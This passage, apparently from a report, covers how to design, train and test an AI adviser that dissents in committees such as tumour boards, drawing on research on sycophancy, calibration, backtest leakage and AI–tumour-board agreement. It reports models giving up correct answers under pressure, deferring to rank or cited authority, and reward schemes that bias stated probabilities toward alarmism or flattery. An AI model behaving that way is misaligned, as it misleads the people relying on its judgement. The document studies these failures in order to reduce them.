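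Training a model only to resist pressure, or only to accept evidence, can make it much worse at the other. Ma and colleagues trained models on pairs of better and worse responses. When they trained one model only to resist pressure, it abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking test, but it also corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often when given evidence. When they trained it only to accept evidence, it corrected more mistakes on a numerical test but also gave in more often to unsupported pressure. Training on both worked better, though in 7 of 16 combinations of model and test the two abilities still did not improve together. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

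*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) similarly reports that simply training models to distrust users could make them reject true corrections. The test used 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) had more success with conversations between models. Two models debated trivia questions, and at each turn the researchers generated several possible replies and followed the conversation from each. A reply earned a point if it was correct, plus a point for every correct answer later in its branch. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should resist persuasion and where it should accept it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.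 The last two columns give its trivia accuracy before and after someone replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| To accept persuasion only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| To resist persuasion only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| To do both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

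Training only to resist gave the lowest rate of misinformation, but the model's accuracy before any challenge varied widely between training runs and was much lower on average. Balanced training also helped teams. Before it, a weaker model debating a stronger one often lowered the stronger one's accuracy, depending on which spoke first. After balanced training, the order hardly mattered. The trained models seemed to choose whichever of the two answers they judged more plausible. This works only if those judgments are sound, so it won't correct a blind spot that the adviser shares with the committee.

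Balanced cases also distort the adviser's probabilities. If the majority is wrong in half of the training cases, the adviser will learn to expect that rate, whereas the real committee's majority may be wrong only 10% of the time. If nothing else differs between the training cases and the real ones, the designer can correct this by dividing the adviser's odds that the majority is wrong by nine. A stated probability of 60%, which is odds of 1.5, then becomes odds of about 0.17, or a probability of 14%. Without the correction, the adviser would object to decisions that are probably right.

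### Training a model to argue with itself

Writing good opposing arguments for thousands of cases takes a lot of work. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had the model produce its own. In what they call self-disagreement training, each exchange has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, without knowing whether it is correct.
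3. The model reads the argument, rules on whether the challenger's answer is right, and gives a final answer.

The model earns 1 point for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct ruling on the challenge and 1 for a correct final answer (2 if both its first answer and the challenger's were wrong). It loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer or refusing a right challenge. If its first answer was right and the challenge is wrong, holding firm after a correct ruling earns 2.4 points in total, and giving in after a wrong ruling earns 0.5. If its first answer was wrong and the challenge is right, changing its answer after a correct ruling earns 1.4, and refusing after a wrong ruling loses 0.5. The difference is 1.9 points in both cases, so the reward does not favour holding firm over giving in, or the reverse.

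Abbasloo and Cheng tested the trained models on 327 questions against 17 challengers, 15 of which were models that played no part in the training.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Gemma-2 9B before | Gemma-2 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Accepted a right challenge to a wrong answer | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

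Much of the change was that the trained models held firm more often. By the earlier calculation, Qwen gains from this shift if it is right in more than 46% of disagreements, and Gemma if it is right in more than 37%. The models also became better at telling good challenges from bad. Abbasloo and Cheng gave the original and trained versions of Gemma identical first answers and challenges, and adjusted the original to change its answer as rarely as the trained one. The trained version still ended up with more right answers, by 7.5 points against one challenger and 4.4 against another. They estimate that training gave Qwen about a third of the improvement that perfect decisions would have brought.

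In further comparisons, training the model only to answer correctly did not stop it from giving in, and neither did training it to revise its answers without opposing arguments. Training with challenges unrelated to the model's answer produced less than half of the full method's gain on nine other benchmarks. A larger model's challenges worked no better than the model's own, so a designer may not need a second model for training.

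All the training questions had answers that a program could check, but a tumour board's cases often have no such answers. Even when a patient does badly, another treatment might have been worse. Designers could train the adviser in the general skill on questions with clear answers, then use the committee's own record to adjust its probabilities. It is unclear how well the skill would carry over to the committee's cases.

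### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Self-disagreement training rewards right answers, but the adviser also has to say how likely the leading option is to be wrong. A designer can reward accurate estimates with the Brier score, (q − x)², where q is the probability the adviser states and x is 1 if the leading option proves wrong and 0 if it proves right. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the adviser's real estimate is p. It then expects a score of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The average is

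p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The adviser can't change the last term, p(1 − p), which reflects the uncertainty of the case. The term (q − p)² is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The adviser therefore gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating its real estimate. If that estimate is 30%, saying "30%" gives an expected score of 0.21, while "60%" and "0%" both give 0.30.

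Some scores that look sensible lack this property. If the designer used the absolute difference between q and x instead of its square, an adviser with an estimate of 30% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. It would learn to report every doubt below 50% as 0%, including many that a committee would want to hear.

The Brier score also rewards an adviser for distinguishing risky decisions from safe ones. In the earlier example of 200 decisions, the calibrated adviser scores 0.072. An adviser that gives 10% every time scores 0.090, although it is calibrated too. The alarmist adviser scores 0.116, which is worse than the adviser that gives every decision the same probability.

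*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses squared error to bound how often an AI consultant picks the wrong answer, and a similar bound applies here. If the adviser predicts an error whenever q is at least 0.5, each mistaken prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25. The share of mistaken predictions therefore can't exceed four times the average Brier score. For the calibrated adviser, this bound is 29%, well above the true share of 10%.

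The designer can score the adviser's estimate twice, once before it hears the members and once after. An adviser that drops a correct objection under pressure, or ignores a good answer to a false one, will get a worse second score. The derivation shows which answer the score rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained this way will be calibrated on a new committee's cases.

### How rewarding disagreement creates a contrarian

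Rewarding an adviser for objecting, as a way to reduce sycophancy, can teach it to object to everything. The simplest such reward gives it a point for every correct objection and doesn't penalise false ones, so it never does worse by objecting. Penalising all agreement has much the same effect. Shapira and colleagues instead propose penalising only agreement with false claims.

A small bonus added to an honest score also does harm. Suppose the adviser's reward is the negative of its Brier score plus a bonus of d × q, so that it earns more for stating a higher probability of error. Its expected reward, leaving out the term it can't change, is

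−(q − p)² + dq

This is highest when q = p + d/2. With d = 0.4, the adviser adds 20 percentage points to every estimate. In the example of 200 decisions, its four estimates of 2%, 7%, 28% and 50% become 22%, 27%, 48% and 70%. With an objection threshold of 0.24, its objections rise from 41 to 100, the same number as the alarmist adviser's.

Rewarding agreement has the reverse effect. If d is −0.4, the adviser subtracts 20 points wherever it can and objects to only 12 decisions. This is sycophancy, and members' approval can act as the same kind of reward.

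Rewarding an adviser for defending a fixed position also discourages honesty. Jiang and colleagues compared debates, in which two AI consultants had to defend their first answers, with discussions, in which each could adopt the other's answer. A third model then judged which answer was right, and it was correct 49.2% of the time after the debates and 62.1% after the discussions. This is probably partly because the consultants could settle many disagreements themselves in the discussions, leaving the judge less to decide.

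A committee that wants to hear more doubts can lower the objection threshold instead. The adviser will then speak more often, but the committee can still take its probabilities at face value.

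## Testing whether the dissent is calibrated and useful

A committee should accept its adviser's probabilities as stated only after someone has checked them on cases like those the committee decides. The designer can do much of this checking before the adviser is used in a real meeting, starting with old decisions whose outcomes the committee knows.

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the adviser receives the file as it stood on the day of a past decision and estimates how likely the leading option is to be wrong. The designer then compares the estimates with what happened. Beforehand, the designer has to remove everything written after that day, including corrected reports and file names that give away the result.

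The choice of cases can also give away results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who choose past questions know what has happened since. For example, they are less likely to ask how a company did in a given year if it has since shut down. A committee might mainly remember its failures. The designer should therefore replay every decision from a fixed period. The adviser also shouldn't search the web during a replay, because later information gets past date filters. In one example from *Pitfalls*, a date-restricted search returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

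A harder problem is that the outcome may be in the model's training data. This is unlikely for a tumour board's patients but quite possible for a company's collapse or a published judgment. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. That paper's method splits the model's reasoning into single claims and dates each one. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trained models to reason only from earlier information. On three tasks, including predicting legal outcomes, this cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

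Even partial leakage can make an adviser look much better than it is. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, consider a model that moves the estimate it would make without leakage a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. This multiplies its error by 1 − w and its squared error, which the Brier score measures, by (1 − w)². If w is 0.5, the squared error falls by three quarters. An adviser that would have given a failed purchase a 30% chance of failing would say 65%, and its score would improve from 0.49 to 0.12.

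The usual check for leaked answers is whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have seen the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, apparently because a model knows more about events close to its cutoff. Equal scores before and after the cutoff also don't prove that a model hasn't seen the answers.

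Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. One looks for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff, since without leakage errors should rise gradually as the model's knowledge fades. The other uses a second model with an earlier cutoff, whose training data can't include the outcomes, to estimate how much of the difference in errors is due to fading knowledge. Rewording a question can detect some leakage but not measure it. For a committee, the simplest solution is to replay only decisions whose outcomes emerged after the cutoff, even if that leaves few cases.

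### Planting a majority

The next test is whether the adviser holds its view when it should. The designer can turn the replayed cases into paired discussions like those used in training, one where the majority is wrong and one where it is right, and keep the arguments in both equally confident and long.

An adviser that never changed its mind would show perfect resistance to a wrong majority, and only a test with a right majority would reveal that its receptivity was zero. The designer should also test the adviser on the kind of case the committee decides. One model that Hussain and Nielbo tested was the steadiest on both multiple-choice tests but gave up 63% of its correct answers to short factual questions.

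The designer can then keep the argument the same and change the speaker. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested how models responded to answers endorsed by people of different ranks, from medical students to board-certified physicians and from first-year law students to senior counsel. Wrong endorsements lowered accuracy by 2 to 36 percentage points, and the loss grew with the endorser's rank. The models also became more confident in their mistakes. Correct endorsements had a larger effect as rank rose too, improving accuracy more. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), AI agents were more persuasive when they had the higher status, though the effect was smaller in larger models.

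Some deference to rank is reasonable if senior members are right more often. Suppose the adviser estimates a 50% chance that the leading option is wrong, and then a member with independent reasons says it is right. If senior members are right in 80% of such disputes and junior members in 75%, the estimate should fall to 20% after a senior member speaks and to 25% after a junior one. That justifies a five-point difference, but a 30-point difference would mean the adviser was deferring to job titles.

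The designer should repeat the test with the claim attributed to a document. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that a single note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer reversed 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. Kumar could also suppress deference to sources inside a model without reducing agreement with users as much, and vice versa. An adviser that disagrees with the chair may therefore still defer to an outdated guideline.

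### How little a small sample proves

The replays can also be used to check calibration. Suppose the adviser made 40 objections at a stated probability of 30%. If it is calibrated, 12 should be right on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 2.9, and the count will fall between 6 and 18 about 98% of the time. A result in that range is weak evidence of calibration, because an adviser whose "30%" objections were right only 20% of the time would also land in it 84% of the time.

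To estimate the true rate to within five percentage points, a designer would need about 320 objections at that level. In the earlier example, the calibrated adviser gave a probability near 30% in only 29 of 200 decisions, so collecting 320 such objections would take more than 2,000 decisions.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Where the model predicted a 90% risk, the observed rates ranged from about 60% to 100%. One rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. A committee that is wrong 10% of the time would need 1,000 or 2,000 decisions to meet it. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for each model, because the number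 needed also depends on how the predictions are spread.

A smaller committee can still detect a badly miscalibrated adviser by adding up its stated probabilities of error for every decision, including those where it stayed silent, and comparing the total with the number of actual errors. The alarmist adviser's estimates for the 200 decisions add up to 56 expected errors. If those estimates were accurate, the actual number would nearly always fall between 45 and 67, but it was 20. Fifty decisions would usually be enough to reveal the problem. The check is crude, though, because overstated and understated risks can cancel out. An adviser that said "10%" every time would pass, since its total would also be 20.

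Anyone who checks the results every month and stops as soon as they look bad will also reject some good advisers. Checking the data five times at even intervals raises a test's false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) provides tests that remain valid however often someone checks.

Replays have an advantage over live meetings here. When a committee accepts an objection and drops the leading option, nobody finds out whether that option would have failed. Live records therefore contain outcomes mainly for the objections that members rejected, which may have been the weaker ones.

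### Randomised meetings

A calibrated adviser can still worsen a committee's decisions if members follow its false objections. Testing for this requires comparing meetings with and without the adviser, because members also change their minds in ordinary discussions.

The adviser can prepare any objections it has to each case but present them in only a randomly chosen half of the committee's meetings. It makes sense to randomise whole meetings and tell members when the adviser is absent, because if it withheld some objections in a meeting it attended, members could mistake its silence for approval. The designer also knows which objections the committee didn't hear, and so can focus on the cases where the adviser had an objection, comparing decisions made with and without hearing it.

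One committee still makes too few decisions for this test, so many committees would have to take part. In the earlier example, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the adviser adds about three right decisions in every 200. A trial comparing all decisions would need about 12,500 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Comparing only decisions with an objection reduces the number needed to about 6,500.

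A single committee can learn more from practice meetings on old cases from elsewhere, where the designer makes sure that the leading option is wrong in half the cases. The correct answer is known immediately, and no patient is at risk. However, members may argue less hard or defer more readily when their decision has no consequences.

### From raw counts to a verdict

The published measures of reliance suit such a trial fairly well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and set out eight possible results, according to whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were right. An older approach counts every wrong answer given after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had held that answer from the start. Two newer measures avoid this:

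- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people end up right when they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people end up right when they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines them into an appropriate reliance ratio, the first measure divided by one minus the second. A ratio of 1 means people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. The ratio was about 1.8 (64/35) for the dermatology physicians who used CORA. Few comparisons with other professionals are possible because 20 of the 22 studies tested novices.

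Suppose a committee holds practice meetings on 240 old cases, all yes-or-no decisions to which the adviser has an objection. The counts are invented.

| What the committee heard | Leading option | Cases | Ended with the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objection | Wrong | 60 | 30 |
| The objection | Right | 60 | 48 |
| No objection | Wrong | 60 | 6 |
| No objection | Right | 60 | 57 |

Relative AI reliance is 30/60, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 48/60, or 80%. The ratio of 50% to 20% is 2.5, which looks good. The committee also made 78 correct decisions with the objections and 63 without them.

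These figures overstate the adviser's benefit in two ways. First, the committee corrected 10% of its wrong choices and abandoned 5% of its right ones without any objection, so the objections themselves account for a = 0.40 and b = 0.15. Second, half of the objections in the trial were correct, compared with 14 of 41 in the committee's real work. Over 200 real decisions, the adviser would correct 5.6 wrong choices and overturn 4.1 right ones, and the interruptions would do as much harm as overturning another 0.8. The committee would be 0.7 decisions better off, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +4.5, so it is unclear whether the adviser helps at the present threshold of 0.24.

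With L = M = 100 and c = 2, the measured rates give a new threshold of (15 + 2)/(40 + 15), or 0.31. The adviser would then object only to the 12 decisions it rates at 50%, correcting 2.4 wrong decisions and overturning 0.9 right ones. After allowing for interruptions, the net gain would be 1.3 decisions, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.4. This supports using the adviser at the higher threshold, but the result should be confirmed on new cases because the same data produced both the threshold and the estimate. The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about whether half of those 12 objections would be right, or for similarities between cases in the same meeting.

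The reason the gain is so small also matters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by following advice too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. If the chair merely told members to be more sceptical and this halved both a and b, the gain at the original threshold would disappear. Members would benefit more from objections they can check.

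### When the truth arrives late or never

Some outcomes take years to emerge, and others never show whether the adviser was right. In those cases, a panel of outside experts can judge the case from the file as it stood at the time. The experts should answer separately, without knowing which option the committee favoured, whether the adviser objected or what happened next. They shouldn't consult the model that the adviser runs on. The designer can measure the panel's own accuracy by mixing in some cases with known outcomes.

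Experts often disagree, as the physicians who reviewed AI Consult's records did. The rate at which they agree with each other gives the designer a standard for the adviser. If two experts chosen at random agree on 70% of cases, and the adviser agrees with a random expert on 68%, these results give the designer little reason to think the adviser is worse than another expert. If it agrees on only 45%, either it has found something the experts missed or it is objecting without good reason, and someone should read its objections to find out which.

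The designer can also treat each expert's verdict as an outcome and calculate a Brier score. If two of five experts reject the leading option, the adviser scores best by saying "40%", for the same reason as before. This score rewards the adviser for predicting what experts think, so an adviser that correctly saw a problem all five had missed would score poorly.

It helps to score the adviser's reasons separately from its conclusions, because an adviser can reach the right conclusion through a false claim, a problem that Raees and Papangelis note in research on AI explanations. Reviewers can check whether each objection names a specific fact, whether the fact is true, and whether the members had failed to mention it. To test whether the fact is material, the designer can give half of the experts a file that includes it and the other half the same file without it. If 60% of the first group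 reject the leading option and only 20% of the second do, the fact matters. The score should deduct points for false claims, because otherwise the adviser will score highest by listing everything it can find.

### Monitoring the adviser in use

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist includes recording how often people disagree with a system, sampling decision logs for audit, and periodically testing people without the system. The EDPS wrote it for automated decisions, but most of it also applies to committee advice.

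The adviser's objection rate is the easiest measure to track. If it normally objects to 20% of decisions, a month with 40 decisions should bring about 8 objections, and anything from 3 to 13 could be chance. A count well outside that range may mean that the cases have changed, a document feed has broken or the adviser has become more compliant. The chair should also track the share of objections that have no answer in the minutes. A rising share suggests that the objections are poor or members have stopped listening.

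It is harder to notice when members stop raising doubts themselves. The private notes help because members write them before the adviser speaks. Suppose 30% of notes contained a doubt before the committee began using the adviser, and 15% do six months later. Proposals may have improved, or members may be leaving the criticism to the adviser. If doubts become more common again in meetings without the adviser, the second explanation is more likely. If they don't, the chair can give members an old case with a known flaw and see whether anyone spots it.

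Agreement rates are just as ambiguous. The EDPS (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean that the system was good or that officers no longer exercised their own judgment.

After any update to the model, its instructions or its document search, the designer should rerun the replays and planted majorities on the same cases and compare the results case by case. If the updated model has a later training cutoff, its training data may include the outcomes of some of those cases, so an apparent improvement on them may be leakage. The designer therefore also needs a supply of recent cases.

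### Planting errors to keep members alert

Airports use threat image projection to check whether X-ray screeners are still paying attention. The system adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage, identifies each threat as fictional after the screener responds, and records how many the screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the fictional threats on average.

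Planted threats may also improve detection directly. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that seldom appeared, and mixed in extra displays that always contained one. In one of the four experiments, this raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no change in false alarms. Telling people what they had missed improved results but wasn't essential.

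However, when all the planted targets were of one kind, people got no better at finding the other kind. A committee that practises only on missed drug interactions may therefore get no better at noticing that nobody has mentioned the patient's wishes. Becker and colleagues also cite research finding that airports using threat image projection detected more threats than other airports did, but detailed performance data are classified.

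In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a similar exercise that tests whether people recognise mistakes planted in AI advice. They argue that such drills should become standard practice, with healthcare as their main example. A committee drill needs two kinds of planted error: a false objection to a sound option, and silence about an option with a known flaw. The second tests whether members still check for themselves.

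The errors have to look real. Screeners thought 34% of the projected images had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats. A designer can avoid this by reusing mistakes the adviser made in replays and keeping its usual wording and citations.

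The EDPS checklist recommends planting errors only where this won't harm the people affected or the operators' performance, so a committee should use closed cases. Members should know that drills take place but not when, and should be told the answer immediately after each one. In the mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. A committee that saw errors that often in drills might start to dismiss correct objections, so the chair should include some correct objections and count how many of them members reject. None of these studies tested how often a committee should hold drills.

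## Using a dissenting adviser on a tumour board

A tumour board has so little time for each patient that an adviser can object only briefly, and only to a few decisions. Researchers recorded 30 meetings of three British boards, which discussed 822 patients. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* reports that the breast cancer board averaged 2 minutes 25 seconds per patient, the gynaecological board 2 minutes 30 seconds and the colorectal board 3 minutes 20 seconds. The gynaecological board averaged 43 patients per meeting. *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* covers the same meetings but gives an overall average of 1 minute 34 seconds, with discussions lasting from 6 seconds to more than 15 minutes. By either account, boards settle many cases almost at once and spend longer on a few.

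### Who speaks and what goes unsaid

The coordinators, who organise these boards' meetings, spoke 1% of the time, according to *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*. The surgeons talked far more than the specialist nurses, although there were 12 of each, so a nurse who knows what a patient wants may have little chance to mention it.

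Boards often decide without such information. *Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care* examined 336 discussions by boards for brain tumours, sarcomas, and liver and bile duct cancers. The patient's other illnesses came up in 48.5% of the discussions, their psychological state in 8.9% and their preferences in 4.2%. Some boards leave preferences out on purpose. At the Swiss centre described earlier, for example, the treating physician was expected to consider them after the meeting, according to *Team functioning across different tumour types*.

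These omissions seem to affect treatment. *The initiation of the second-step intradisciplinary tumor board discussion* cites one study in which clinicians did not carry out 15.1% of board decisions, and another in which they fully carried out only 80.1%. The main reasons included patients' other illnesses and their wishes. An adviser that asked about both could help the board avoid some recommendations that clinicians would not carry out.

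Members also report that rank affects decisions. In *Use of the theoretical domains framework and behaviour change wheel*, surgeons said that hierarchy and dominant members often influenced the final recommendation on surgery. In *Risk, uncertainty and decision-making*, Marold, Lassalle and colleagues found that board members thought a steep hierarchy contributed to poor decisions. These are members' impressions, and neither study shows how many decisions a more equal group would have made differently.

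A tumour board's minutes are a poor guide to how much its members disagree. In *When teams disagree*, Chambers, Enoch and colleagues (2023) searched the records of a Sydney hospital and found dissent in 30 of 7,737 discussions (0.39%). They think this is probably an undercount, and 27% of the members they surveyed felt uncomfortable voicing dissent. In a separate survey of 136 doctors at four Australian hospitals, 85% had at some time disagreed with a board's decision in an important way, but 71% had not formally dissented. A chair therefore can't tell from the minutes whether a board needs a dissenter. An adviser that objected to a fifth of decisions would put dissent on record about 50 times as often as the Sydney hospital did.

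### Why agreement with the board is a poor measure

Most studies of AI for tumour boards score the AI by how often it agrees with the board. This method counts every disagreement as the AI's error, even if the board was wrong.

Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025), in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, followed 100 patients through a board in Van, Turkey. A physician who had not attended the meeting compiled each patient's file, and ChatGPT recommended a treatment from it. The board never saw the answers. The paper gives the agreement as 76.4% and also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.764. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

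κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The paper's table of decisions shows that the AI and the board agreed on 84 patients. Chance agreement is the board's rate for each recommendation multiplied by the AI's rate, summed over all recommendations. The board recommended treatment before surgery for 45% of patients and the AI for 37%, which contributes 0.45 × 0.37, or 0.17. The total is 0.32, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32), or 0.76. The paper's kappa is therefore correct, but its percentage agreement should be 84%.

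Ten of the 16 disagreements were about whether to operate immediately or give another treatment first. For example, the AI recommended surgery for a patient with pancreatic cancer whom the board considered inoperable because the tumour had grown into blood vessels. Dogan and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual circumstances the AI did not take into account, but they did not follow the patients to see which recommendations led to better outcomes.

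Even the corrected figure is a poor measure of the AI's accuracy. Suppose each patient had one right treatment and the board chose it for 90 of the 100. If all ten of the board's mistakes were among the 16 disagreements, and the AI was right in those ten cases, it would have been right for 94 patients. If all ten were among the 84 cases where the AI agreed with the board, it would have been right for only 74. An AI that copied the board would score 100% for agreement but never correct a mistake.

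### Watson for Oncology

Much of the older evidence concerns Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". It relied mainly on American guidelines and specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson, in which its agreement with boards and other clinicians ranged from 23.2% to 95.8%.

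Location explains part of that range. *The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Park and Chae, 2023) compared Watson with a South Korean board on 322 patients with stomach cancer. Watson and the board agreed for 97% of patients with stage I cancer but only 46% of those with stage IV. All 26 disagreements in stage IV involved a drug combination that was common in Korea and Japan but missing from Watson's options. A dissenting adviser with the same gap would have objected to treatment for more than half of the stage IV patients without finding a problem specific to any patient. An adviser therefore needs the guidelines that its own board follows.

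The agreement rate also depends on how agreement is defined. Across all stages, the board's choice was among Watson's "recommended" treatments for 73% of patients. Including Watson's "for consideration" treatments raised the figure to 87%.

Dogan and colleagues describe an Indian study of breast cancer in which Watson's recommendations initially matched 73% of the board's decisions. The board had made those decisions between 2014 and 2016, and Watson assessed the same patients in 2016. When the board reviewed the disagreements blind, agreement rose to 93%, which removed roughly three quarters of Watson's apparent errors. However, this review could only increase agreement, because it left out the patients on whom Watson and the board had agreed. The board might have changed its mind about some of those patients too.

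### Where AI and boards disagree

Reviews published in 2026 still report widely varying agreement between AI systems and tumour boards. Wu and colleagues found agreement between 23.2% and 99% across 59 studies of many kinds of system. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) gives a range of 62–76%, though the upper figure appears to be Dogan and colleagues' kappa misread as a percentage. Liu, Wang and He warn that agreement with a board doesn't prove that a recommendation is correct. In the largest study covered by *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026), three language models agreed with the board on 62.5–65.4% of 1,423 cases.

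The type of decision makes a large difference, as these results from individual studies show.

| Decision | Agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II colon cancer: drug treatment or observation | 91% | Liu and colleagues |
| The same patients: observation or one of two drug treatments | 70% | Liu and colleagues |
| Bowel cancer that has spread to the liver | 67% | Nikitaras and colleagues |
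| The same patients, with the AI told whether surgery was possible | 93% | Nikitaras and colleagues |

Agreement between the AI and the board is generally high where guidelines give a clear answer. Wu and colleagues report that when a system applying Dutch colorectal guidelines disagreed with the board, the guidelines offered no recommendation in 92% of cases. Agreement tends to be lower for patients who are over 70 or frail, for rare tumours such as sarcomas, and where treatment has to be weighed against quality of life. In these cases the AI often recommends more treatment than the board. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* lists overtreatment of frail patients and occasional life-threatening recommendations among the models' weaknesses.

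Some of these disagreements arise because the AI lacks facts that the board has. In the liver study, telling the AI whether surgery was possible raised its agreement with the board from 20 of 30 patients to 28. But that fact nearly gives away the answer, so the result doesn't show that the AI could have judged operability itself. An adviser that hasn't been told how frail a patient is should ask before recommending stronger treatment.

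Models also differ in how readily they recommend more tests. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* reports that GPT-4 disagreed with the board in 3 of the 6 cases where the board wanted more tests. By contrast, one of the models in a German study described below recommended more examinations instead of a treatment for 7 of 17 patients.

### Finding out who was right

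A better study would have someone judge the disagreements. *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, in ESMO Daily Reporter, describes a study of 106 patients in Hyderabad, India, in which ChatGPT and the board agreed fully on 54.7% of patients and partly on another 33%. Where they partly agreed, the AI's recommendation was judged better for 21 patients and the board's for 14, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Nikitaras and colleagues review another study, which checked disagreements about colorectal cancer against German guidelines. Where the AI and the board differed substantially before treatment, the guidelines supported the board in 94.1% of cases. Guidelines are an imperfect standard too, because departing from them may be best for a frail patient.

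It would also help to know how often two boards disagree. TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations* describes a study, now recruiting, that will give 100 invented cases from five areas of cancer to five models and to two independent boards in each area. The agreement between the boards will be a standard for the models, much like the agreement between experts discussed earlier.

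### Studies that measured changed decisions

Very few studies have shown a board the AI's answer and then recorded what the board did. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) did so for 17 patients in Mainz, Germany. Two small models running on an ordinary laptop prepared recommendations in advance, and the board saw them only after reaching its decision as usual. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if the AI had raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged.

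The board changed one of the 17 recommendations, after one of the models pointed out an unrelated abnormality that a scan had shown and nobody had followed up. That model had ranked the board's preferred treatment first for only 35% of patients, so a study of agreement would have rated it poorly. The models also made serious mistakes, such as overlooking earlier radiotherapy recorded in the file. Members judged the models' information potentially harmful to the patient in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other. Newer and larger models would probably make fewer such errors.

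Nikitaras and colleagues cite a study by Perez and colleagues that found a larger effect in general cancer boards that used an AI during the discussion. Its input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. These figures show that boards will act on an AI's advice, but they don't measure whether the changes were improvements. Wu and colleagues describe a French system for breast cancer. After it was introduced, adherence to guidelines rose from 79.2% to over 93%. Other changes at the same time could have contributed, and following guidelines more often does not necessarily mean treating patients better.

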